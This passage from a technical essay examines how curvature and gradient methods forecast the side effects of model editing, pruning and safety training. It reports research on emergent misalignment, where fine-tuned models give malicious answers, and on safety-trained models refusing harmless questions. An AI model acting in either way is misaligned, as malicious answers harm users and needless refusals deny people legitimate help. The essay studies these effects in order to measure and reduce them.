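Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer, which requires no curvature matrix, preserved performance on the three benchmarks just as well as CrispEdit. The model learned more of the edits with CrispEdit, and the gap widened at 10,000 edits, where it learned 77.4% with CrispEdit and 53.5% with single-layer fine-tuning. The curvature matrix thus seems to have helped mainly by allowing the model to learn more of the edits.

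Plain fine-tuning damaged some abilities much more than others. MMLU hardly changed, while GSM8K fell by 23.5 points and IFEval by 24.3. The sample outputs suggest that repetition is the reason. When asked about the status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, the fine-tuned model answered "endangered species" and then kept repeating the phrase. A model with this fault can still choose the right letter in a multiple-choice exam, but it will have trouble with a worked math problem. The older way of testing edits did not reveal this fault because it supplied the correct answer's earlier tokens at each step. Plain fine-tuning learned 99.1% of the edits under that test.

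CrispEdit did less well on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, where ZsRE edits lowered the IFEval score from 48.3 to 32.8. The choice of the threshold γ also mattered more than the paper's claim of robustness suggests. With γ at 0.5, Llama's math score held up after ZsRE edits but fell to 43.5 after CounterFact edits, compared with 75.0 when γ was 0.6. Users apparently have to try several values and measure the damage, as with λ in EWC.

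### What one hundred examples can protect

The amount of reference data made surprisingly little difference. Ikram and colleagues repeated the ZsRE edits with curvature from different numbers of Wikipedia samples, keeping γ at 0.9:

| Reference samples | Edits learned (%) | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 46.8 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
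| 1,000 | 75.9 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

Ten samples of encyclopedia text barely helped, but a hundred were enough to protect both grade-school math and formatting skills. This result is encouraging for preventing damage but rather discouraging for predicting it. A hundred such samples can hardly contain much math or many formatting instructions, so the sharpest directions in the matrix are probably ones that nearly all text depends on, such as those needed to produce fluent sentences and to stop at the right point.

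If arithmetic, translation and honesty all share these directions, their curvature matrices will be similar, and their forecasts will rise and fall together. A ranking would then depend on the smaller differences between the matrices, which are harder to estimate and weren't measured in this experiment. A more informative experiment would compute one matrix from math problems and another from formatting instructions, then check whether each protects its own skill better than the other matrix does. If a matrix computed from Wikipedia text works equally well for both skills, it contains little information about individual behaviors, at least in the directions that CrispEdit removes.

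Preserving a model's behavior on general text can leave its answers to neighborhood prompts unprotected. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, CrispEdit's specificity on these prompts was 55.2%, compared with 69.1% for AlphaEdit and 89.4% for the unedited model. CrispEdit did better on general skills, scoring 76.5 on GSM8K compared with 37.5 for AlphaEdit. Which editor appears to do more damage therefore depends on whether locality is measured with neighborhood prompts or general skills.

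One would expect this if directions that are flat for Wikipedia as a whole are steep for particular facts. Other researchers use the same property to remove memorized text from a model. Protecting the facts nearest to an edit requires reference data about those facts, or some other way to tell which ones are at risk.

### Gradient similarity

GradSim is an earlier attempt to predict which facts an edit will affect. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed two gradients on the unedited model, one for the answer to the edited fact and one for the answer to a related fact. GradSim is the cosine similarity between them, which is the first-order term h·g divided by the gradients' lengths, and it does not use curvature. Both gradients are for the old answers, so the score does not depend on the new answer.

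Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and a Llama 2 model with ROME and MEMIT, then measured how well each edit carried over to the facts it implied. The correlation between GradSim and this carryover reached 0.85. The data formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The gap between the clusters may account for part of the correlation, in which case GradSim would be less useful for comparing facts within a cluster.

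Gradient similarity helped to explain some failures of model editing. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for facts and their negations were very similar. When a bilingual model was edited in one language and asked about the fact in the other, the edit carried over poorly, and the gradient similarities between the two languages were mostly near zero.

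These results all concern changes that an edit should produce, or at least changes to the same fact in another form. An appendix covers the two kinds of RippleEdits test in which facts should stay the same, preservation and relation specificity. On these tests, GradSim did not correlate significantly with the change in the correct answer's log-probability. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that GradSim applies specifically to wanted ripples. However, forecasting side effects requires predicting changes to facts that should stay the same, which GradSim failed to do here.

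GradSim did better in a later test. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, paired edits with control facts, many of them about unrelated subjects, and measured how much each control fact changed. Across three models and five editing methods, GradSim's rank correlation with the size of the change was between 0.31 and 0.69. The 2024 appendix, by contrast, also took into account whether the original answer became more or less probable. GradSim may therefore help somewhat in predicting how much a fact will change, but little in predicting the direction. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which probably raised the correlations.

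The paper's own method, CLaRE, did better with less computation. It runs the unedited model on both facts and takes the cosine similarity of the internal activations at a single middle layer. The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.92. The figures for Llama 3 are uncertain because the main results give 0.80 to 0.88 for the shift in its logits, but a layer-by-layer analysis of what the paper describes as the same pairs gives only 0.62 to 0.71.

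ROME's formula helps explain why activation similarity works for this family of editors. In the formula, the change in the layer's output for another fact depends on how similar that fact's key is to the edited fact's key, and facts with similar activations tend to have similar keys. The shortcut may not work for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many layers and doesn't follow that formula.

### The neighborhood of an edit

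In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (June 2026) compared several predictors on wanted and unwanted changes together. For each edit, they built one set of facts that should change and another that should stay the same. If the edit replaces the US president, for example, the first lady should change too, but the capital and the currency should not. They made each edit separately in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using five methods.

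On average, the edited models gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and lost the right answer for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit lost the most, 71.2%, despite its protected null space. Facts about the same subject probably have keys very close to the edited fact's key, so an update that changes the edited fact will tend to affect the others too, regardless of its effect on Wikipedia facts in general.

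The researchers measured three quantities on the original model:

- Key-space coupling is the cosine similarity between the edited fact's key and another fact's key.
- Gradient similarity is GradSim computed only on the weights of the edited layer.
- Neighborhood sensitivity is the density of the keys for the facts to preserve. It is 1 divided by their average squared distance from their mean.

They divided the edits into three equal groups by each quantity and compared the average outcomes. Edits with closer keys had more unwanted damage. Wanted changes were most successful at moderate closeness, apparently because an editor has trouble giving different new answers to facts with nearly identical keys. Higher gradient similarity was associated with more wanted changes for most methods, but its association with damage was weaker, which fits the 2024 appendix. Neighborhood sensitivity was the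 clearest sign of damage, with models losing more facts when the preserved keys were close together.

Neighborhood sensitivity, the clearest predictor of damage in this study, is computed without the edited fact's key, the new answer or the update, so it is a fragility baseline like Jin and Ren's rule. Huang and colleagues didn't combine the three quantities or report how well these rank individual facts, and they describe the patterns only as correlations.

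They did use key similarity to design an editor that limits the change in a fact's value more strictly when the fact's key is close to one they want to preserve. On Llama 3, removing this limit lowered the relation-specificity score from 72.4% to 56.1% and the preservation score from 63.8% to 44.6%. The limit clearly helps, but removing it also removed the ordinary restraint on the size of the change. Replacing the limit with a uniform one would have shown how much key similarity contributes.

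## Rare behaviors that average curvature hides

The fourth premise of the forecasting argument is that the reference data cover the behavior. A curvature matrix is an average over those data, so even a fragile behavior contributes little to the matrix if it rarely appears in them. A direction can therefore be flat on average but very steep for a rare behavior.

### Dilution

Suppose a behavior appears in 1 of every 10,000 tokens and has a curvature of 500 along some direction that nothing else depends on. It adds only 500/10,000 = 0.05 to the average curvature. A step of 0.1 in that direction then has two very different effects:

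- The average loss rises by ½ × 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.00025.
- The behavior's own loss rises by ½ × 500 × 0.1² = 2.5.

A rise of 2.5 nats in loss cuts the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.07. Perplexity on the reference data would go from 10 to 10.0025, a change too small to notice.

Suppose that along a second direction, every token has a curvature of 0.5. This direction has ten times the average curvature of the first, so a method like CrispEdit would freeze it sooner. But the same step along it raises the loss on the rare behavior by only 0.0025.

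*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) derives this dilution for a linear softmax classifier. Once the classifier has learned to recognize a class, the curvature for that class's weights is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)π, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class and π is the class's share of the data. The curvature is the same for every class at the start of training and comes to depend on class frequency as the model learns.

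Leaving out the slope is also riskier for rare behaviors. At a minimum of the average loss, a behavior that makes up 1 token in 10,000 can have a slope of −10, balanced by a slope of 0.001 on everything else. A step of 0.1 would then raise or lower that behavior's loss by about 1, depending on the step's direction. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) found steeper gradients for smaller groups in a network that classified photographs of faces by ethnicity. As they pruned the network by setting more and more of its smallest weights to zero, accuracy held steady or rose for the group with 42% of the photographs and dropped drastically for the group with 7%.

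A small reference set may also miss the behavior altogether. According to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), the default set for pruning language models is 128 samples of web text with 2,048 tokens each. We would expect about 26 of those 262,144 tokens to involve the behavior. If the behavior comes in passages of 100 tokens, the set has roughly a 77% chance of containing no such passage.

### Deleting the flat part of a model

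The most direct evidence on flat directions comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, deleted low-curvature parts of OLMo-2 7B and measured which abilities suffered. They worked in three steps:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and computed the K-FAC factors for its MLP matrices, using labels sampled from the model.
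2. They split each matrix into components along pairs of K-FAC eigenvectors, much as CrispEdit splits a gradient.
3. They kept the sharpest components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

The final edit covered two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which is a rise in loss of 0.18. The deleted components were individually flat, but together they held about 40% of the estimated curvature in those matrices, so some general damage was to be expected. The damage to particular abilities was very uneven:

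| Ability | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99 |
| Answering factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

Some individual tasks fell outside these ranges. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the average score fell by only 2.4 points, but object counting fell from 62.4% to 39.6% and multistep arithmetic from 29.2% to 11.6%. Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

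The results for facts fit the dilution account best. Accuracy hardly changed for the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the least common, such as a company's chief executive. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model and used an indirect measure.

A comparison with BalancedSubnet, a method that removes individual weights to erase chosen passages, suggests that the curvature edit harms arithmetic and factual recall for reasons beyond their general fragility. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, to 23.6, but the model kept 90% of its score on GSM8K's math problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. On PopQA, a closed-book test of factual recall, it kept 97%, compared with 74%.

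A third edit used no curvature. It deleted the components of the weight matrices with the smallest singular values, which measure how strongly a component transforms its input. The edited model still recited 3.0% of memorized training passages and 17.5% of famous quotations, close to the 3.4% and 16.1% after the curvature edit. The task-by-task results don't include this third edit, so it might also produce the same ordering of abilities as the curvature edit.

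### The activation ratio

Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly each task uses the flat directions. They projected the activations entering a layer onto the eigenvectors of K-FAC's activation factor and grouped these eigenvectors into bands from sharp to flat. A band's activation ratio is the average activation strength in that band for one kind of text divided by the average for another kind. At layer 22, activations for memorized passages were 23% stronger than those for ordinary text in the flattest half of the directions, while activations for ordinary text were 26% stronger in the sharpest tenth.

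The ratios matched the damage in the four tasks shown. In the edited layers, memorized text was about 1.6 times as strong in the flat half of the directions as science questions accompanied by a relevant fact, and the model kept its performance on those questions. Two-digit sums leaned toward the flat directions, as memorized text does, and the model got much worse at these sums.

Computing the ratio requires only the original model and some examples of each task, so it could have been used to forecast the damage. Instead, the paper reports the damage first and then uses the ratios to explain it, for four tasks and without a rank correlation. The researchers also chose which layers to edit, and how much to delete, by checking how well each edit suppressed memorized passages, so the heavy loss of memorized text is unsurprising. The order of the other tasks is better evidence because the search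 didn't target it. A proper test would take little extra work, since the paper already reports the damage for all 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and for 14 exam subjects. Someone could compute the ratio for each and compare the ranking by ratio with the ranking by damage.

### Flat does not mean safe

These results are evidence that curvature carries information about side effects. The researchers computed the spectrum from general text, without choosing a particular task, and deleting its flat end still affected arithmetic and logic differently. But the results are also evidence against the rule behind elastic weight consolidation, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, which is that changing a model is safe where the average curvature is low. For memorized text, most of the damage came from the flat end.

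Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains how both can be true. Changing the weights along a flat direction alters the loss on very few examples, but the loss on those few can change a lot. Individual memorized passages are unusually sharp, but averaging dilutes their sharpness because each passage is sharp in a different direction and makes up a tiny share of the data. The paper says that these sharp directions "largely cancel in the average", which isn't quite right, because contributions to a Fisher matrix can't cancel. The distinction matters because averaging over fewer examples can reverse dilution.

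The deletion experiment shows that flat directions matter to some behaviors, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning disturbs those directions. Deletion removes a huge number of components at once, and the size of each change depends only on how large the component was. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions determined by the gradients, so it may barely change them along the directions that hold a rare fact.

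Some evidence suggests that training on general text can erase a rarely trained behavior, at least in small models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on general text and occasionally inserted examples of an invented task. In small models, updates from general text erased most of what the model had learned about the task before the next examples arrived. Larger models retained more. In the 20-million-weight model, the gradient from general text often overlapped with the gradient for the rare task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10, though this varied widely between batches. In the 1-billion-weight model, the average was close to zero. These models were still learning the task, so the result may not carry over to an established behavior, but it suggests that the deletion experiment exaggerates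 the danger to large models.

### A separate matrix for each behavior

The obvious remedy is to average over examples of one behavior at a time. In the worked example, a matrix computed only from the rare behavior's tokens would give a curvature of 500 instead of 0.05. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines such a matrix for refusal alone.

Finding suitable examples is harder than storing the curvature estimates. K-FAC estimates for 300 behaviors in a 7-billion-weight model would take at least 17 terabytes at four bytes per value, which is manageable.

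Pruning experiments show how much the choice of examples can matter. SparseGPT, a pruning method, tries to keep each layer's outputs on the reference data as close as possible to the originals, which is the same criterion as MEMIT's penalty. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, used it to remove half the weights from two models that reason step by step, with a million tokens of reference data each time. The table gives the accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

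| Reference data | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B (%) | Qwen3, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 74.4 | 56.4 |
| Math problems without solutions | 81.2 | 47.0 |
| Math problems with the model's own reasoning | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| No pruning | 93.6 | 96.2 |

The reference data had to resemble what the model processes while solving a problem. Data that only matched the topic weren't enough, and for Qwen3 they did worse than web text. CrispEdit, by contrast, protected grade-school math with a hundred samples of encyclopedia text, perhaps because its edits change the model far less than removing half its weights does.

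Narrow reference data protect a narrow set of abilities. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), pruning with math data preserved math ability but not reasoning in other fields. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models pruned with math data scored 10.7 points lower than models pruned with their own reasoning on a wider range of problems. *UniComp* (2026) used only reasoning problems as reference data when rounding weights to lower precision, and the score on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell from 79.6 to 54.6. If reference data for different behaviors protect different abilities, their curvature matrices probably differ enough for a forecaster to use them for ranking.

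### Behaviors that nobody has listed

To compute a separate matrix for a behavior, someone still has to think of the behavior and collect examples of it. This is a practical problem because many behaviors that matter for safety are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same frequency as in the worked example. On a set of such conversations chosen to be difficult, the earlier version of GPT-5 responded as intended 27% of the time, and the updated version 92%. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance on the chatbot, or mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for new models until that update.

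Collecting 1,000 such messages by random sampling would mean reading about 10 million. An automatic detector would help, but with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would flag about 100 harmless messages for every real one. Someone would also have to decide what it should detect.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical precision. In nine of them, general text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer who checked only average quality would have approved all nine. Four of the nine used GPTQ, which rounds weights using curvature computed from reference text. The study didn't vary that text, so the drop in refusals may have other causes.

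Some unexpected behaviors do not lie in flat directions. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether this happens along unusually flat directions in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The directions linked to misalignment had about seven times the curvature of random ones. That may still be low, because random directions in a large network are nearly flat. Nadaf derived the directions from models that were already misaligned, so the measurement was possible only after other researchers had discovered the behavior.

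A response can also be rare when the situation is common. Suppose a model encourages a user's delusion in 1 of 10,000 replies, and a single weight sets the log-odds of doing so. The Fisher information is then about 0.0001. Raising the log-odds by 5 makes the bad reply 146 times as common, at 1.5% of replies, but the quadratic forecast of the KL divergence is ½ × 0.0001 × 5² = 0.00125. The exact KL divergence is also small, at 0.014, so a better approximation wouldn't help. The gradient of the bad reply's log-probability would easily reveal the change, but computing it requires a written example of the bad reply.

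Forecasters could partly avoid the need for a list by computing the quadratic forecast for each passage in a large collection instead of averaging over them. They would use an actual or guessed update and read the passages with the highest values. Twenty million tokens would include about 2,000 from the behavior in the worked example, each with a forecast 10,000 times the average. Nobody would need to name the behavior beforehand, but the collection would have to include the situation that triggers it.

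## The alignment tax of safety training

Safety training is targeted fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. It often makes the model worse at other things, such as math or following instructions, and researchers call this loss of general ability the alignment tax. They measure the tax in benchmark scores but use curvature to forecast losses, so the tax is a test of the fifth premise, that a rise in loss means a change in behavior.

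### How researchers measure the tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

tax = Φ(original model) − Φ(safety-trained model)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. A negative tax is a gain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count every gain as a tax of zero, which discards the direction of the side effect.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an alignment tax to Askell and colleagues, who studied in 2021 whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it mixed in pretraining-style examples, which can reduce losses in ability. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) then measured the tax of reinforcement learning from human feedback,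 which trains a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The tax on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation rose with the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after training was the most efficient remedy.

Under the quadratic forecast, going only half as far along an update should give about half the gain in safety but, for an ability whose slope is near zero, only a quarter of the damage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report scores that allow a rough check. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) to refuse harmful requests in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model, and SFT followed by DPO. In five of the six runs, the IFEval score for following instructions fell by at least 7 points.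 Averaging the weights kept 40% to 62% of the gain in resistance to jailbreaks but only 15% to 37% of the IFEval drop. These results fit the forecast, but scores could also follow this pattern because small changes in loss often leave every answer the same.

Some researchers report no tax. *FuSaR* (2025) reports that training on reasoning with the dangerous details hidden improved both safety and reasoning. Scores on some benchmarks also reportedly rose after training on SafeChain, a safety dataset with long written-out reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which is too strong if these results hold up.

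### The tax on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested the SafeChain result on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained all of its weights for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests from either SafeChain or their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which every response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. AIME is a math competition with 30 problems.

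| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than Qwen had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the scores much less, but left the model giving harmful answers much more often than DirectRefusal did. On two other reasoning models of the same size, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points, and SafeChain lowered them by 1 and 8. LIMO, the model that lost 8 points with SafeChain, still gave harmful answers about as often as before.

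Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Their GPQA result was almost identical, a drop from 60.1% to 35.4%. But MATH-500 fell only from 92.6% to 74.4%, a loss of 18 points compared with 43 for Huang and colleagues. Math therefore lost more points than science in Huang and colleagues' experiment but fewer in this one, which limits how reliable a forecast of the ranking can be. The difference may come from the testing, since Xie and colleagues limited responses to 5,000 tokens and used another model to grade them.

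Most of Xie and colleagues' experiments used a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Its average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after safety training with DirectRefusal, 40.7% with the STAR-1 safety dataset and 21.1% with the R1-ACT safety dataset. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole drop. After R1-ACT training, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

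Their explanation is that safety datasets contain text unlike anything the model would write itself. To test this, they had the model rephrase each DirectRefusal response in its own words before training on it. The reasoning average after training was 48.7%, up from 18.5% with the original responses, and the safety score was 96.3%, slightly down from 99.5%. In a related experiment with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they increased the rephrased share from none to all.

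This is a good reason to base forecasts on the training data itself. The original and rephrased datasets train the same behavior, so a rule based on the topic or on the general fragility of reasoning would predict equal damage from both. A forecast that uses the gradient of the training text could at least distinguish them.

The evidence on LoRA is less consistent. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion weights on DirectRefusal, using LoRA of rank 1, the most restrictive setting. The best 7-billion-weight versions beat the original on every math, science and coding test, and their safety scores were about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger model lost a little accuracy. Choosing the best of ten saved versions inflates these results somewhat, but the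 contrast with full fine-tuning is large.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Llama 3.1. After SFT and DPO, its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with full fine-tuning and to 16.8 with LoRA. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA, a hundred times the rate for full fine-tuning. Using LoRA therefore doesn't guarantee a small tax on its own.

### Which abilities fall

The six full fine-tuning runs by Sun, Zhang and colleagues share tests and safety data, which makes them useful for finding a pattern. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, SimpleQA tests short factual answers from memory, and HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless responses.

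| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Llama, both | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −10.2 | −26.1 | −24.0 | −7.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| AdvGLUE | −4.4 | −13.1 | −11.8 | −8.1 | −3.0 | −10.6 |
| SimpleQA | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| HHH | +1.3 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| MMLU | −1.1 | −4.9 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPQA | +1.7 | +0.7 | +4.0 | 0.0 | −2.9 | −3.2 |

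The ranking of tests by points lost is fairly stable across runs. Leaving out DPO on Qwen, which changed little, the average rank correlation between pairs of runs is 0.70. IFEval and AdvGLUE have the largest drops in all five of these runs. Llama's gains on GPQA are probably noise, since it started at 22.9%, slightly below what guessing would give.

Stability helps forecasters, but it makes curvature harder to justify. Anyone using the fragility baseline could have guessed much of the order for Qwen from the Llama results, without computing anything. Curvature would be useful if it could predict the exceptions, such as HHH falling by 8.7 points when Llama was trained with DPO but rising slightly with SFT.

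The ranking also depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. SimpleQA scores never fell by more than 2.8 points, but both models started with very low scores on it, so the drops were between 53% and 87% of the original score. In every run, this was the largest percentage drop on any test.

General benchmarks can miss the refusal of harmless requests, the side effect most closely related to safety training. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all of the harmless but dangerous-looking questions that Xie and colleagues took from XSTest. After DirectRefusal training it answered 49.8% of them, and after training on only ten DirectRefusal examples it answered 51.8%. The phishing developer's training may therefore put the translation of genuine security notices at greater risk than translation in general.

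### When one value moves others

Safety training may also change a model's values. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) built 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action that supports or violates that value. They had models judge the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention on one target value. Their analysis covers 56 specific values, grouped into ten broad ones such as security, power and tradition.

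Their tax measures how closely the ten values move together. For each pair of values, they take the rank correlation between the two sets of shifts across all the examples, which gives a 10 × 10 matrix R. The tax for the whole system is

nVAT = ‖R‖ / √10

where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations. Like the KL divergence, this counts welcome and unwelcome changes alike.

Chen and Shen steered four models with examples in the prompt and found nVAT scores between 0.09 and 0.15. The formula as written can't give less than 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the calculation presumably leaves those entries out. If so, an nVAT of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two different values. Which values moved most depended on the target, which is encouraging for forecasting specific interventions, though conformity,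 tradition and security were often among them.

Chen and Shen fine-tuned only one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. When they trained it to put less weight on power, DPO moved the target by up to 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, with an nVAT of 0.12 to 0.16. SFT never moved it by more than 0.029 in the intended direction, and in four of the six checkpoints the target moved the wrong way. Chen and Shen write that SFT produced the larger gains, but in their results DPO did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training. But the scenarios would make good reference data, since a forecaster could compute a curvature matrix for each value and compare the forecasts with the average shifts.

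### From loss to score

Suppose a model gives a correct 20-token answer with probability 0.90. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the loss rises by 0.05 per token, the answer's probability is multiplied by e^(−20 × 0.05) ≈ 0.37 and falls to 0.33. If the test accepts only that exact answer and the model samples its responses, accuracy drops from 90% to 33%.

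Now suppose the model gives the correct letter on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.90. A rise in loss of 0.5, ten times as large, lowers this to 0.55. The model still chooses the correct letter, because no other option can have a probability above 0.45. A forecast of loss per token would rank the multiple-choice test as far more damaged, although its score doesn't change.

This may partly explain why safety training hardly affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but cut both models' SimpleQA scores by more than half. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format.

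For reasoning models, a single token can matter more than all the rest. Suppose a worked solution has 2,000 tokens, and safety training lowers the probability of starting to reason at length from 0.99 to 0.30. The loss on that token rises by 1.19, which adds only 0.0006 to the average over the solution. But the model would skip the long reasoning in 70% of its attempts. DirectRefusal, with its short, fixed thoughts, could plausibly have this kind of effect. The loss can also overstate the harm, because a model can become less likely to write one particular solution while solving just as many problems in other ways.

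In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared models' losses on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusal. For Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, the correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.994. Bach and colleagues interpret such high correlations as a sign that the model's safety mechanisms survive fine-tuning. But ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of the same model raised its rate of harmful responses on another test from 0% to 24.7%, so the near-perfect correlation did not reveal that refusal had weakened.

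A forecaster can predict score changes from loss more accurately by treating each test separately. The original model's answer lengths and margins show how much the loss on a test can rise before the score changes, and the forecaster could make a separate forecast for the tokens that determine whether the model reasons or refuses. Without some conversion from loss to score, even perfect loss forecasts could give the wrong ranking of scores.

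### Removing the slope from safety updates

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried to lower the tax with orthogonal gradient projection, which uses slopes rather than curvature. They chose 200 examples of helpful responses and 200 of truthful ones to represent general ability. During safety training, the method repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on samples from each reference set.
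2. Turn the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂.
3. Replace the safety gradient s with s − (s·u₁)u₁ − (s·u₂)u₂, and update the weights with the result.
4. Recompute the reference gradients every 30 steps for SFT or every 5 for DPO.

Each update is then perpendicular to both reference gradients. The term h·Δ, which the quadratic forecast leaves out, is therefore zero for both reference losses, apart from sampling noise and changes since the last recomputation.

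Projecting out two directions from billions considerably reduced the loss in IFEval scores. After SFT and DPO, Qwen scored 64.0 with the projection and 51.9 without it, compared with 64.3 originally. Llama scored 57.7 instead of 43.3, still well below its original 67.3. The projection barely changed Qwen's safety scores, but it lowered Llama's resistance to jailbreaks from 99.9 to 94.5, and from 97.7 to 85.9 after DPO alone. Some of Llama's IFEval recovery may therefore come from weaker safety training. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without the projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general examples mixed in.

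Further tests on Qwen with SFT show what each set of reference examples protects:

| Reference examples | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| Helpful responses | 1.2 | 58.0 |
| Truthful responses | 3.7 | 62.9 |
| Grade-school math | 3.4 | 60.6 |
| Helpful and truthful | 3.6 | 63.0 |

Math examples protected factual recall almost as well as the truthful responses did, while the helpful responses barely protected even instruction following. We wouldn't expect this if each gradient protected mainly its own ability. As with CrispEdit and its hundred Wikipedia samples, most of the protection seems to come from something that many abilities share, which doesn't help to rank those abilities.

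Recomputing the gradients was essential for SimpleQA. With gradients from only the original model, the SFT score was 1.0, little better than the 0.8 without projection. After the weights move by Δ, the slope of a reference loss changes from h to about h + HΔ, so recomputing the slope indirectly accounts for curvature. Part of the benefit may also come from drawing new examples each time. Either way, slopes measured before training barely protected factual recall, which is discouraging for forecasts made before training from slopes alone.

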